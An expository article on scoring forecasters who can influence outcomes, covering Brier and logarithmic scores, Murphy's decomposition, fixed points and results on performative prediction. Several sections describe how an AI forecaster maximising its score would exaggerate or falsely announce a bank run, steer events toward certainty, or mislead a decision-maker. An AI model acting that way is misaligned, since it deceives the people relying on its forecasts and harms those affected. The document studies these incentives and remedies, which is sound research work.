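# Scoring forecasts when the forecaster can influence the outcome

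## Forecast scores, calibration and forecasters who affect events

A forecast score is a rule that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome. Weather services use scores to compare forecasters and computer models, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants. The standard scores reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, provided they have no effect on the event. Weather forecasters meet this condition. A central bank that forecasts a recession may not, and an AI system may not if many people read and act on its forecasts. A forecaster who can influence the event can earn a better score by making the outcome more certain. A score for such a forecaster therefore has to reward good forecasts without also rewarding interference.

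### The Brier score and strict propriety

The most common score for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the squared error of the forecast, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a 0.7 chance gets 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts.

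(Brier's own version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly twice the modern figure.)

Now suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and wonders what to report. A report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A bolder report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and a timid 0.5 also costs 0.25. The general pattern is easy to see once the terms are multiplied out. If the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is

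q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p enters only through (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a general definition, in which a score is proper if the forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome comes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

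Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. One example is the absolute error, |p − y|. If the true probability of rain is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. A forecaster graded this way should therefore forecast rain with certainty whenever it is more likely than not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper.

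The other term in the formula, q(1 − q), is the penalty that even an honest forecaster has to expect, and it depends only on how uncertain the event is. Subtracting the Brier penalty from 1 gives a score where higher is better. The honest forecaster's expected score is then G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), and the graph of G is the honest-score curve. The curve is at 1 when the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and falls to 0.75 at q = 0.5. This dip does no harm if the forecaster can't influence q, since it only reflects that some events are harder to predict than others.

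### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People often judge forecasters by a different standard, calibration, which requires that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, a forecaster's rain forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days given a probability of 0.3 and about 80 of the 100 days given 0.8. Meteorologists also call such forecasts reliable.

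Calibration is useful because it lets the user take the numbers at face value, but it is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 40 days in every 100, a forecaster who says 0.4 every morning is perfectly calibrated. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the base rate is always a reliable forecast, but few people would call it informative, since it is the same every day and can't help anyone decide which day to hold a wedding.

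Brier examined 85 real precipitation forecasts and found that rain followed only half of those that gave it a probability of 0.8 or more, so he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He added that judging how useful forecasts are requires knowing how often the forecaster uses each probability, as well as how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, because forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful.

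### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. For example, a forecaster might use only two probabilities of rain over 100 days. On 50 of the days the forecast is 0.2, and it rains on 5 of them. On the other 50 the forecast is 0.8, and it rains on 35. The forecasts distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely, but they are too high in both groups, where the actual rates were 0.1 and 0.7.

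Adding the penalties directly gives 5 × 0.64 + 45 × 0.04 = 5 for the low group and 35 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.64 = 11 for the high group. The total is 16, so the average Brier score is 0.16. To apply Murphy's split to this score, let n_k be the number of the N forecasts in group k, P_k the forecast given in that group, r_k the rate at which the event then happened, and b the base rate over all N occasions.

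- Reliability is the average of (P_k − r_k)², weighted by group size. It measures calibration error, so despite the name a high value is bad. In the example it is 0.1² for both groups, or 0.01.
- Resolution is the weighted average of (r_k − b)². It measures how far the groups differ in what happened. The base rate is 0.4 and both groups lie 0.3 away from it, which gives 0.09.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the variance of the outcomes taken together. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

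The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, and 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 is indeed 0.16.

Murphy's proof was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, offers a much shorter route, which starts by imagining two other forecasters who face the same days. One of them issues the recalibrated forecasts, replacing each stated probability by the rate at which the event happened in that group (0.1 and 0.7). The other gives the base rate every time. Write B for the average Brier score of the forecaster in question. Then, trivially,

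B(issued) = [B(issued) − B(recalibrated)] − [B(base rate) − B(recalibrated)] + B(base rate).

Everything on the right cancels except the term on the left. We still have to show that the brackets are Murphy's terms, and most of the proof follows from the formula for the expected penalty. Within a group where the event happened at rate r_k, a constant forecast P_k has an average penalty of (P_k − r_k)² + r_k(1 − r_k), while the recalibrated forecast has an average penalty of r_k(1 − r_k). The difference is (P_k − r_k)², which averages over groups to reliability. Similarly, the base-rate forecast's average penalty in each group exceeds the recalibrated forecast's by (b − r_k)², which averages to resolution. Over the whole set, the base-rate forecast has an average penalty of b(1 − b), which is uncertainty.

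| Forecasts on the same 100 days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Recalibrated: 0.1 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Base rate: always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident: 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Even the overconfident forecaster beats the perfectly calibrated one who always says 0.4.

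Siegert analysed 27 years of an American climate model's forecasts of whether each European summer would be warmer than the one before. Their Brier score of 0.139 decomposed into about 0.023 for reliability, 0.125 for resolution and 0.241 for uncertainty. He got these figures by sorting the forecasts into five bins, some of which held only four summers. In one of those, the average forecast was 0.54, but only one of the four summers was warmer than the one before. When he recalibrated with a smooth curve instead of bins, the reliability term fell to 0.010 and the resolution term to 0.113. A calibration error estimated from a few dozen forecasts therefore depends a good deal on the estimation method.

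Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, can be split into uncertainty, resolution and reliability. He treats scores as penalties. Entropy is the expected penalty for reporting the true probability q, and divergence is the extra expected penalty for reporting p instead. Uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate. Resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the event rate for each forecast, and reliability is the average divergence between each forecast and its event rate. For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)², so these definitions reduce to Murphy's formulas.

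He also shows that resolution tracks how much information a forecaster has, where information is defined without reference to scores. Suppose one forecaster could produce a perfect statistical imitation of another's forecasts by adding random noise to his own. Then the first forecaster knows at least as much as the second, and the first forecaster's resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper score.

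Resolution can also be calculated from the honest-score curve. The recalibrated forecaster in the table earns G(0.1) = 0.91 on half the days and G(0.7) = 0.79 on the other half, an average of 0.85. The base-rate forecaster earns G(0.4) = 0.76 every day. The gap of 0.09 is the resolution, and it exists only because the curve is convex.

The uncertainty term is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events, so it cancels when we compare their scores, but it matters if a forecaster can influence the events. Suppose a forecaster could make it rain on 95 of the 100 days, without knowing which 95, and said 0.95 every morning. The forecasts would have no resolution, but both uncertainty and the Brier score would fall to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with a score of 0.15 for the best possible use of real knowledge in the table.

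### "Playing the system" and the missing influence

Brier wanted a new score because forecasters were gaming the old ones. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, and a main complaint was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful. A forecaster could either ignore the scoring scheme or choose forecasts to suit it, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier remarked that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a verification scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this was hard or perhaps impossible to achieve in general, but argued that it could be done for probability forecasts by using a squared-error score.

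His worry was about how a score might affect what the forecaster says. The paper doesn't discuss forecasters changing the weather, because they couldn't. But his criterion is that a score should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and read literally, that also rules out a score that tempts a forecaster to cause floods.

The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the restriction explicitly in his 1956 paper on the value of information, which was about paying an expert for probabilities. He assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and notes that most later work on scores also makes it, usually without stating it.

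In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) summarized the paper using the example of a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed. The client must first get the weatherman to report his real subjective probabilities, and then get him to carry out the costly experiments the client would want. McCarthy also discussed cases where a contractor's actions determine the outcome, and conjectured that the only way to motivate such a contractor fully is to sell him the business. This may be sound advice about contractors, but it suits forecasting poorly because it works by making the contractor care how things turn out, and someone who buys a forecast would usually prefer a forecaster with no stake in the event.

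### Influence, fixed points and steering

An influential forecaster is a person or AI system whose forecast or other conduct changes the probability of the event being forecast. Boeken and colleagues give everyday examples. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a gloomy economic outlook changes what investors do. The simplest way to describe influence through the forecast itself is with a function f, where f(p) is the event's probability if the forecaster publishes p.

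When a forecast can affect the event, it is no longer clear what an honest forecast is, because a probability that was right before publication may be wrong afterwards. The sensible requirement is that the forecast be right once it is published, so that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the event after p is published. Such a forecast is a fixed point. Boeken and colleagues use the same idea to define a correct forecast, and trace it to economists writing in 1954.

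A fixed point does not always exist. In one of their stylised examples, the authorities impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, while a forecast of one half or less makes it 1, so no forecast can be correct. This happens because the authorities' response changes abruptly at one half. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point. There is exactly one if, in addition, the probability always changes by less than some fixed fraction, below one, of any change in the forecast. Other events have several fixed points, so the forecaster can choose which of several correct forecasts to publish.

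Steering means changing the outcome to earn a better score, either through the forecast itself or by other means. For example, a manager who has predicted that a project will finish late can delay the paperwork. The prediction may then turn out to be accurate, so an auditor who checked only the forecasts would find nothing wrong.

Two small examples cover most of what can go wrong.

In Example 1, publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability 0.45 + 0.25p. The event might be the success of a fundraising appeal whose donors give a little more readily when they hear that it is likely to succeed. With nothing published, the appeal has a 0.50 chance. But announcing 0.50 raises the probability to 0.575, which makes the announcement wrong. Announcing 0.575 raises it again, to about 0.594. Repeating the correction leads to 0.60, where 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.60. That is the only fixed point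 and so the only honest forecast. The influence is modest, since any announcement leaves the probability between 0.45 and 0.70. Because exactly one honest forecast exists, the example isolates the question of whether the score leads the forecaster to give it.

In Example 2 the forecaster can announce 0.5 or 0.9, and either forecast becomes accurate once it is announced. The event might be the failure of a shaky bank this year. If a respected forecaster says 0.9, depositors leave and the chance of failure rises to about 0.9; if the forecaster says 0.5, enough of them stay to keep it at 0.5. Both announcements are fixed points, so an honest forecaster could make either, but the Brier score favours 0.9. The expected penalty is 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.09 for announcing 0.9, which correspond to 0.75 and 0.91 on the honest-score curve. The forecaster therefore scores better by pushing the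 bank towards failure. Pushing the chance of failure down to 0.1 would score equally well, if that announcement were available, because the Brier score does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad.

People once worried about this kind of influence mainly in central banks and pollsters. The worry now extends to AI systems, which forecast about as well as the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in late August. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Better forecasts give people more reason to act on them, which gives the forecaster more influence.

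### Three tests for a score

A score for influential forecasters has to do several things at once, and it helps to check them separately.

The honesty test is whether the best-scoring report is a fixed point. In Example 1, the test is whether the forecaster scores best by announcing 0.60. Strict propriety is not enough to determine this, because its definition holds the event's probability fixed while the report varies, and in Example 1 the probability changes with the report.

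A scoring scheme passes the indifference test if an honest forecast earns the same expected score whatever the probability. Under such a scheme, the forecaster has no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.5 in Example 2, or to delay any paperwork. The Brier score fails the test, as the bank example shows.

A scoring rule passes the informativeness test if a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones scores better than one who always gives the base rate. The Brier score passes, by 0.15 to 0.24 in the table above. The test is meant to rule out trivial solutions such as a flat fee, paid regardless of the forecast or the outcome. A flat fee gives a forecaster no reason to steer the outcome, but also no reason to learn anything about it.

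The idea of requiring a forecaster to be indifferent to an event's probability came up in an online forum, in the comments under a post by Johannes Treutlein and co-authors about AI systems whose answers to questions may affect the world. One reader noted that a forecaster can gain points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable, while proper scores take only accuracy into account. The reader then asked whether someone could devise a score that gives an honest forecaster the same expected score whatever the event's probability. Such a score would remove the reward for extreme probabilities.

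The same reader doubted that the slope could be removed without damaging something else, most likely the incentive to report one's true belief. A possible solution was to use batch statistics, grading sets of predictions together instead of one at a time. Even then, the reader suspected that a forecaster would always gain from knowing which statements were true, even if that knowledge only helped the forecaster lie about them more skilfully afterwards.

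As suspected, a score that grades each event on its own cannot be strictly proper and also have a flat curve, because strict propriety forces the curve to bend. A flat curve would give the well-informed forecaster in the table the same score as the one who says 0.4 every morning, since the 0.09 difference between their scores comes entirely from the curve's sag.

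## The Brier score and other proper scores under influence

Every strictly proper score fails the indifference test, and it usually fails the honesty test too when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Both failures come from the bend in the honest-score curve. The same bend rewards information, so these scores pass the informativeness test.

### Why honest forecasts cannot all earn the same

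Any score for a yes-or-no event gives a forecaster who reports p one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't. We use the convention that higher scores are better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score S(p, q) is the average of the two values, weighted by q and 1 − q. For a fixed p, the graph of S(p, q) against q is therefore a straight line.

At q = p the report is honest, so the line meets the honest-score curve there, at height G(p). Everywhere else the line has to run below the curve, because under a strictly proper score the honest report would earn more. A straight line that touches a smooth curve once and otherwise stays below it is the tangent, and therefore

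S(p, q) = G(p) + G'(p)(q − p),

where G'(p) is the slope of the curve at p. Gneiting and Raftery give the general result, which also runs the other way: any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper score through this formula.

The slope is how much higher the forecaster's score is if the event happens than if it doesn't. We can call this the forecaster's stake in the event. With the Brier score (subtracted from 1, as before), a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the stake is 0.2. In general, the Brier stake for a forecast of p is 2p − 1, which is zero only at p = 0.5.

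To see that the curve must be strictly convex, take two probabilities a and b and a third, r, that lies a fraction w of the way from a to b. Since the expected score of the report r is a straight line, G(r) = (1 − w)S(r, a) + wS(r, b). Strict propriety makes S(r, a) smaller than G(a) and S(r, b) smaller than G(b), so

G(r) < (1 − w)G(a) + wG(b).

An honest forecast's expected score is a strictly convex function of the forecast probability, so at most two probabilities can give the same expected score.

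A score that is proper but not strictly proper can have a flat curve at height c, but then every report strictly between 0 and 1 earns c whatever happens, just like the flat fee. This is because the line for a report p has to touch height c at q = p without rising above c on either side, so the line must be flat too. Reports of 0 and 1 are a small exception. Their lines touch c at an end, so the score could still penalize a forecaster who called an event impossible and then saw it happen. Giving up propriety doesn't help either. The score y − p, outcome minus forecast, gives every honest forecaster zero on average, but its expected value is q − p, so the best report is always 0.

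### Finding certainty and causing it

The inequality above is Jensen's inequality for two points, and it is also why the score rewards information. Suppose a bank has a 0.5 chance of failing, and an inspection of its books would show that the chance is really either 0.9 or 0.1, with both findings equally likely. An honest forecaster expects a Brier-based score of 0.75 without the inspection and 0.91 after it, whichever result it gives, so the inspection raises the expected score by 0.16. A forecaster who starts a run on the bank and raises its chance of failure to 0.9 gets the same increase.

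With other scores the two gains need not match. But the gain from the inspection is always the average of two other gains, one from pushing the chance up to 0.9 and one from pushing it down to 0.1, so at least one of those must be as large as the gain from the inspection. Any score that grades one event at a time and rewards the research therefore also rewards at least one kind of steering. The forecaster's choice between research and steering then depends on what each costs, and spreading a rumour may well cost less than auditing a bank.

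A principal who knows in advance which probabilities the forecaster can bring about can offset the incentive to choose between them. In Example 2, a fine of 0.4 whenever the bank fails changes the expected scores for honest forecasts from 0.75 and 0.91 to 0.55 and 0.55. The score is still strictly proper because the fine does not depend on the forecast. But the fine only adds a straight line to G and leaves its curvature unchanged, so other probabilities can still score higher. If the forecaster could also move the chance of failure to 0.95 or 0.1, the expected score would be about 0.57 or 0.87. The fine equalizes the scores for two known probabilities, and the principal would have to reset it if either changed.

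### The best report when the forecast moves the event

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out what a forecaster should report to maximise a proper score when the report affects the event. They were interested in "oracle" AI systems, which only make forecasts, but the mathematics also applies to human forecasters, such as newspaper columnists.

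If publishing p makes the probability f(p), the expected score is

G(p) + G'(p)(f(p) − p).

Differentiating with respect to p gives G''(p)(f(p) − p) + G'(p)f'(p), where f' is the slope of influence, the amount by which the probability moves per unit of movement in the forecast. The term with G'' pulls the report towards the truth. The other term is the forecaster's stake in the event multiplied by the effect of the report on the event. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the two cancel:

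p − f(p) = f'(p)G'(p)/G''(p).

The left side is the error in the published forecast. It is zero only if the report has no effect on the event at that point or the forecaster has no stake in the event.

For the Brier score, G'/G'' is p − 0.5. In Example 1 the slope of influence is 0.25, so the condition becomes 0.75p − 0.45 = 0.25(p − 0.5), which gives p = 0.65. When the forecaster announces 0.65, the true probability is 0.6125.

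| Announced in Example 1 | Probability that results | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5750 | 0.25000 |
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.6000 | 0.24000 |
| 0.65 (best score) | 0.6125 | 0.23875 |
| 0.70 | 0.6250 | 0.24000 |
| 0.80 | 0.6500 | 0.25000 |

The Brier score narrowly fails the honesty test here. The forecaster gains only 0.00125 by exaggerating, so a human with any distaste for lying would probably not bother, but a system trained hard to maximise its score might. The table also shows that the score only weakly separates honest from dishonest reports when the forecaster has influence. Announcing 0.70, which is wrong by 0.075, scores exactly as well as honestly announcing 0.60.

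The stake explains the direction of the error. A forecaster who has announced 0.60 earns 0.2 more if the fundraising appeal succeeds, and raising the announcement slightly makes success more likely with almost no loss of accuracy. If the only fixed point were below 0.5, the forecaster would earn more if the appeal failed, and so would exaggerate downwards.

A fine of 0.2 whenever the appeal succeeds would cancel the stake at exactly 0.60 and make the honest report optimal. But the principal would have to know that the answer is 0.60 to set the fine correctly, and would then have no need to hire a forecaster.

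In Example 2, each announced probability matches the one that results from announcing it, so which announcement has the higher expected score depends only on the curve. The logarithmic score favours 0.9, as the Brier score does, with expected scores of about −0.69 at 0.5 and −0.33 at 0.9.

### Extreme forecasts, and how wrong they can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who chooses among several fixed points will never choose one that lies between two others. This again follows from the convexity of the expected score. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster therefore always chooses the highest or lowest fixed point.

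Their bank example has three fixed points. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond, making the actual probability p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are therefore honest, with expected Brier scores of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. But the system scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946 and gives an expected score of 0.946. A system that maximises its expected score would therefore make this announcement, even though it is false and the worst news the system could give the bank.

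They also prove that for every strictly proper score and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some pattern of influence makes that probability the only fixed point but not the best report. The proof starts by assuming that every forecast makes itself true. In that case the expected score is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so some other forecast scores higher than the given one. The proof then weakens the influence very slightly, so that each forecast pulls the probability almost all the way to itself but only the given forecast is exactly right. Expected scores change only slightly, so the other forecast still scores higher. For example, if publishing p makes the probability 0.9p + 0.06, the only honest forecast is 0.6, which has an expected Brier-based score of 0.76. Announcing 1 is off by 0.04, but it raises the probability to 0.96 and has an expected score of 0.96.

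Such cases are typical. For an influence function drawn at random from a smooth family, with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. The theorem requires a twice-differentiable score and influence function, and a distribution in which every single combination of value and slope has probability zero. This excludes forecasters with no influence, such as meteorologists, whose influence function has zero slope everywhere. For everyone else, an honest report could be optimal only if the stake or the slope happened to be exactly zero at the fixed point.

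How large the error can get depends on the score. By the optimum condition, the error is at most the steepest slope of influence times the largest value of |G'/G''|. That value is 0.5 for the Brier score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score, reached near forecasts of 0.18 and 0.82. With a slope of 0.25, as in Example 1, a best report is wrong by at most 0.125 under the Brier score and about 0.056 under the logarithmic score. If the steepest slope is below one, dividing these bounds by one minus that slope bounds the report's distance from the fixed point.

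In Example 1, the logarithmic score hardly improves on the Brier score. The best report is 0.646 instead of 0.65, because the two curves bend in almost the same way near 0.5. The advantage of the logarithmic score appears further from 0.5. Suppose the slope is still 0.25 but the only fixed point is 5/6. A Brier-scored forecaster then announces certainty when the true probability is 0.875, which is the largest error the bound allows. A forecaster on the logarithmic score announces 0.90 when the true probability is 0.85. The logarithmic score makes the penalty for a false certainty infinite, so it never leads the forecaster to claim certainty about an event that remains in doubt. This is useful in practice because people treat "90 per cent" and "certain" very differently.

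Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated yes-or-no events with linear influence and found that, at every slope up to 0.5, the error reached the bound for some fixed point. At higher slopes the errors shrank because the forecasts became increasingly self-fulfilling. For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random influence functions and scored the forecaster with the Brier score. They abandoned 52 runs that took over two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best report and the truth (the square root of the summed squared errors) averaged 0.10, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.04 and 0.14. The best report's distance from the fixed point averaged 0.15. Stronger influence was correlated with larger errors (0.31), but the position of the fixed point mattered somewhat more. Errors of five or ten percentage points can therefore arise without an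 unusual set-up. The simulations don't measure how often such errors would occur in practice, because the random functions weren't chosen to resemble the effect of real forecasts on the public.

### Steep scores

The error bound implies that the best report is always close to the truth if |G'/G''| is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues achieve this with the exponential curve G(p) = exp(Kp)/K. Its derivative is G'(p) = exp(Kp), so the ratio is 1/K at every p. The error is then f'(p)/K, which a large enough K makes arbitrarily small. When the slope of influence is below one, the same method brings the report arbitrarily close to the unique fixed point.

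With K = 10, the condition for Example 1 is 0.75p − 0.45 = 0.025. The best report falls to 0.633, and the resulting probability is 0.608. But the steep curve has a quite different effect in Example 2.

| Score | Best report in Example 1 | Probability that results | Honest pay at 0.5 | Honest pay at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (subtracted from 1) | 0.650 | 0.613 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Logarithmic | 0.646 | 0.611 | −0.69 | −0.33 |
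| Steep, K = 10 | 0.633 | 0.608 | 15 | 810 |
| Steep, K = 25 | 0.613 | 0.603 | 10,700 | 236 million |

The forecaster in Example 2 now earns about 54 times as much for making the bank's failure likely as for leaving it at even odds. Scaling down the payments would not help, because the incentive to steer also grows relative to the incentive to be accurate. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who raises the probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 16 times what they would lose by reporting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5. Under the steep score with K = 10, the gain is 54 times the loss.

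The direction of the incentive also changes. The Brier score is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9, whereas the steep score is 0.27 at 0.1 and 810 at 0.9. Its slope is positive at every probability, so the forecaster has a stake in the event happening whatever the forecast. A mirror-image curve would give the forecaster a stake in the event not happening. That might suit a regulator who wants the bank to survive, but the forecaster would still not be neutral about the outcome.

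The rewards for accuracy also become uneven. With K = 10, reporting 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 loses about 15 points, while reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.8 loses about 298. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that no one would realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and that an AI system trained on such a score may forecast much worse in the range where mistakes lose few points. They also prove that for any proper score that keeps the error below a given limit, the penalty for a small misreport must vary across probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially as the limit shrinks. This holds even among probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4.

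So steep scores come closer to passing the honesty test but fail the indifference test by much more. They might be tolerable where the event has only one fixed point and the forecaster has no other way to affect it. They make things worse where there are several fixed points or the forecaster can delay the paperwork.

### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, even the gain in honesty is limited. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given strength of influence, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. As the influence weakens, the smallest error that any proper score can guarantee shrinks at best in proportion.

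The reason is geometric. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a surface above it, with contour lines like those on a map. The surface's steepness discourages misreporting mainly in the uphill and downhill directions, so the forecaster loses comparatively little score by shifting the report sideways along a contour. The proof constructs an influence function that responds to this sideways movement by pushing the true probabilities uphill, where scores are higher. The forecaster then gains by misreporting sideways, and making the surface steeper increases both the gain and the loss. With two outcomes this can't happen because a forecast can only move along a line.

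For weak influence, the proof shows only that the error is at least about 0.013 times the slope, measured as the distance between the reported and true distributions. The theorem therefore rules out a score that removes the error entirely, but leaves open whether some score could keep it small enough for practical use.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

All these results assume a forecaster who anticipates how the report will affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some ways of training an AI system don't produce such a forecaster. In ordinary supervised learning, for example, the system issues a forecast, an outcome follows, and the training step adjusts the forecast to fit that outcome better. The step treats the outcome as fixed, even though the forecast helped to bring it about.

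In Example 1 with the Brier-based score, the average training step is proportional to 2(f(p) − p). This is zero at 0.60, so training settles on the honest forecast. With the same score, a learning method that follows the forecast's full effect on the expected score adds 0.25(2p − 1) to the step and settles at 0.65. Policy-gradient methods, which reinforce outputs that earned high scores, work this way.

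In Example 2, a procedure that takes outcomes as given could end at either 0.5 or 0.9, depending on where it starts. It has no tendency to move toward or away from the bank's failure.

This is an attractive way to meet the honesty test, since the score remains strictly proper and still rewards information. The paper acknowledges that training may fail to converge, and that a system may pursue a different objective on new questions from the one its training encouraged. It also acknowledges that if developers try many training set-ups and keep the one with the best accumulated score, this favours systems that steer outcomes, even when influence plays no part in any individual training step. The approach doesn't help a principal who employs a human expert, because the expert can look ahead.

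### Drift, reversion and audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies two kinds of influence and adds the possibility of checking up on the forecaster. In the drift model, the probability of the event moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the initial probability is p and the forecaster announces r, the new probability is αr + (1 − α)p, where α is between 0 and 1. A forecast of high inflation might have this effect if people respond by buying early. Example 1 has the same form, with α = 0.25 and p = 0.60.

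In the reversion model, confident forecasts push the event's probability towards 0.5. The new probability is a weighted average of 0.5 and the original probability p. The weight on 0.5 is 4(r − 0.5)², where r is the forecast, so it is zero for a forecast of 0.5 and one for a forecast of 0 or 1. An example is an election in which the favourite's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured.

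Chan proves that in both models no strictly proper score makes p the best announcement, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. The drift model pushes forecasts towards the extremes, as in Example 1, and the reversion model pushes them towards the middle. In a numerical comparison of three strictly proper scores (Brier, logarithmic and spherical), the logarithmic score did worst under reversion, but none was best throughout under drift. It is therefore hard to choose between them without knowing how the public will react.

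Chan's standard of honesty differs from the fixed-point standard, and under reversion the difference is large. Suppose a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning before anyone publishes a forecast. Chan's standard counts 0.9 as the honest forecast, but publishing it lowers the chance to 0.644. The fixed point is about 0.78. The best report under the Brier score is lower than both, at about 0.70. It keeps enough supporters worried to leave the candidate with a 0.83 chance. The forecaster understates the chance because a lower forecast makes victory more certain.

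The further the report r is from p, the more likely an audit is to catch the forecaster, who is then penalized. In Example 1, an expected penalty of 2(r − 0.60)² lowers the best report from 0.65 to 0.61. Larger penalties bring it closer to 0.60, but no finite penalty brings it all the way, because the expected penalty is flat at its minimum. The smallest exaggerations therefore add almost nothing to the expected penalty, while the forecaster's stake in the event still rewards them.

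Chan proposes removing the stake by paying the forecaster a constant amount, so that the audit is the only incentive. The forecaster then does best by announcing exactly p, since that minimises the chance of a penalty, and gains nothing by making the event more certain.

Whether an audit passes the informativeness test depends on what the auditor compares the forecast with. If the auditor subpoenas documents to find out what the forecaster believed, a forecaster who learned nothing and sincerely gave the base rate keeps the whole salary. If the auditor compares the forecast with the true probability, an ignorant forecaster loses money, but the auditor must already know that probability. Chan concedes that the model assumes knowledge of p, that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as a right one, and that scores should also reward learning. It is also unclear how to penalize an algorithm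 for failing an audit. Audits seem most useful as a supplement where records of the forecaster's reasoning exist.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

When a forecast affects an event only through a decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each action the decision-maker might take. In the outbreak example from Boeken and colleagues, no single forecast could be correct, but two conditional forecasts are correct whatever the authorities do in response. A large outbreak has probability 0 with social distancing and probability 1 without it.

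This ensures that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may still not want to give it. Suppose one plan has a 0.5 chance of success and another has 0.25, and a manager adopts whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster tells the truth, the manager adopts the better plan and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster says 0.2 for the better plan and 0.25 for the worse one, the manager adopts the worse plan and the expected penalty is about 0.19. The false forecast can't be checked because nobody tries the better plan, and the forecast for the adopted plan is accurate.

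The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues covers a worse case, in which the best-scoring forecast is wrong even about the outcome of the action taken. It applies to ordinary scores, which depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the chosen action. It assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. The forecast may determine that choice, or the choice may be random, with every action always having some chance of being taken.

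The one condition on the score is that some false forecast of an easy event must earn more than an honest forecast of some hard event, though less than an honest forecast of the easy one. The Brier score meets this condition. On average, an honest forecast of an even-odds event earns 0.75, a forecast of 0.8 for an event with probability 0.9 earns 0.90, and an honest forecast of 0.9 for that event earns 0.91.

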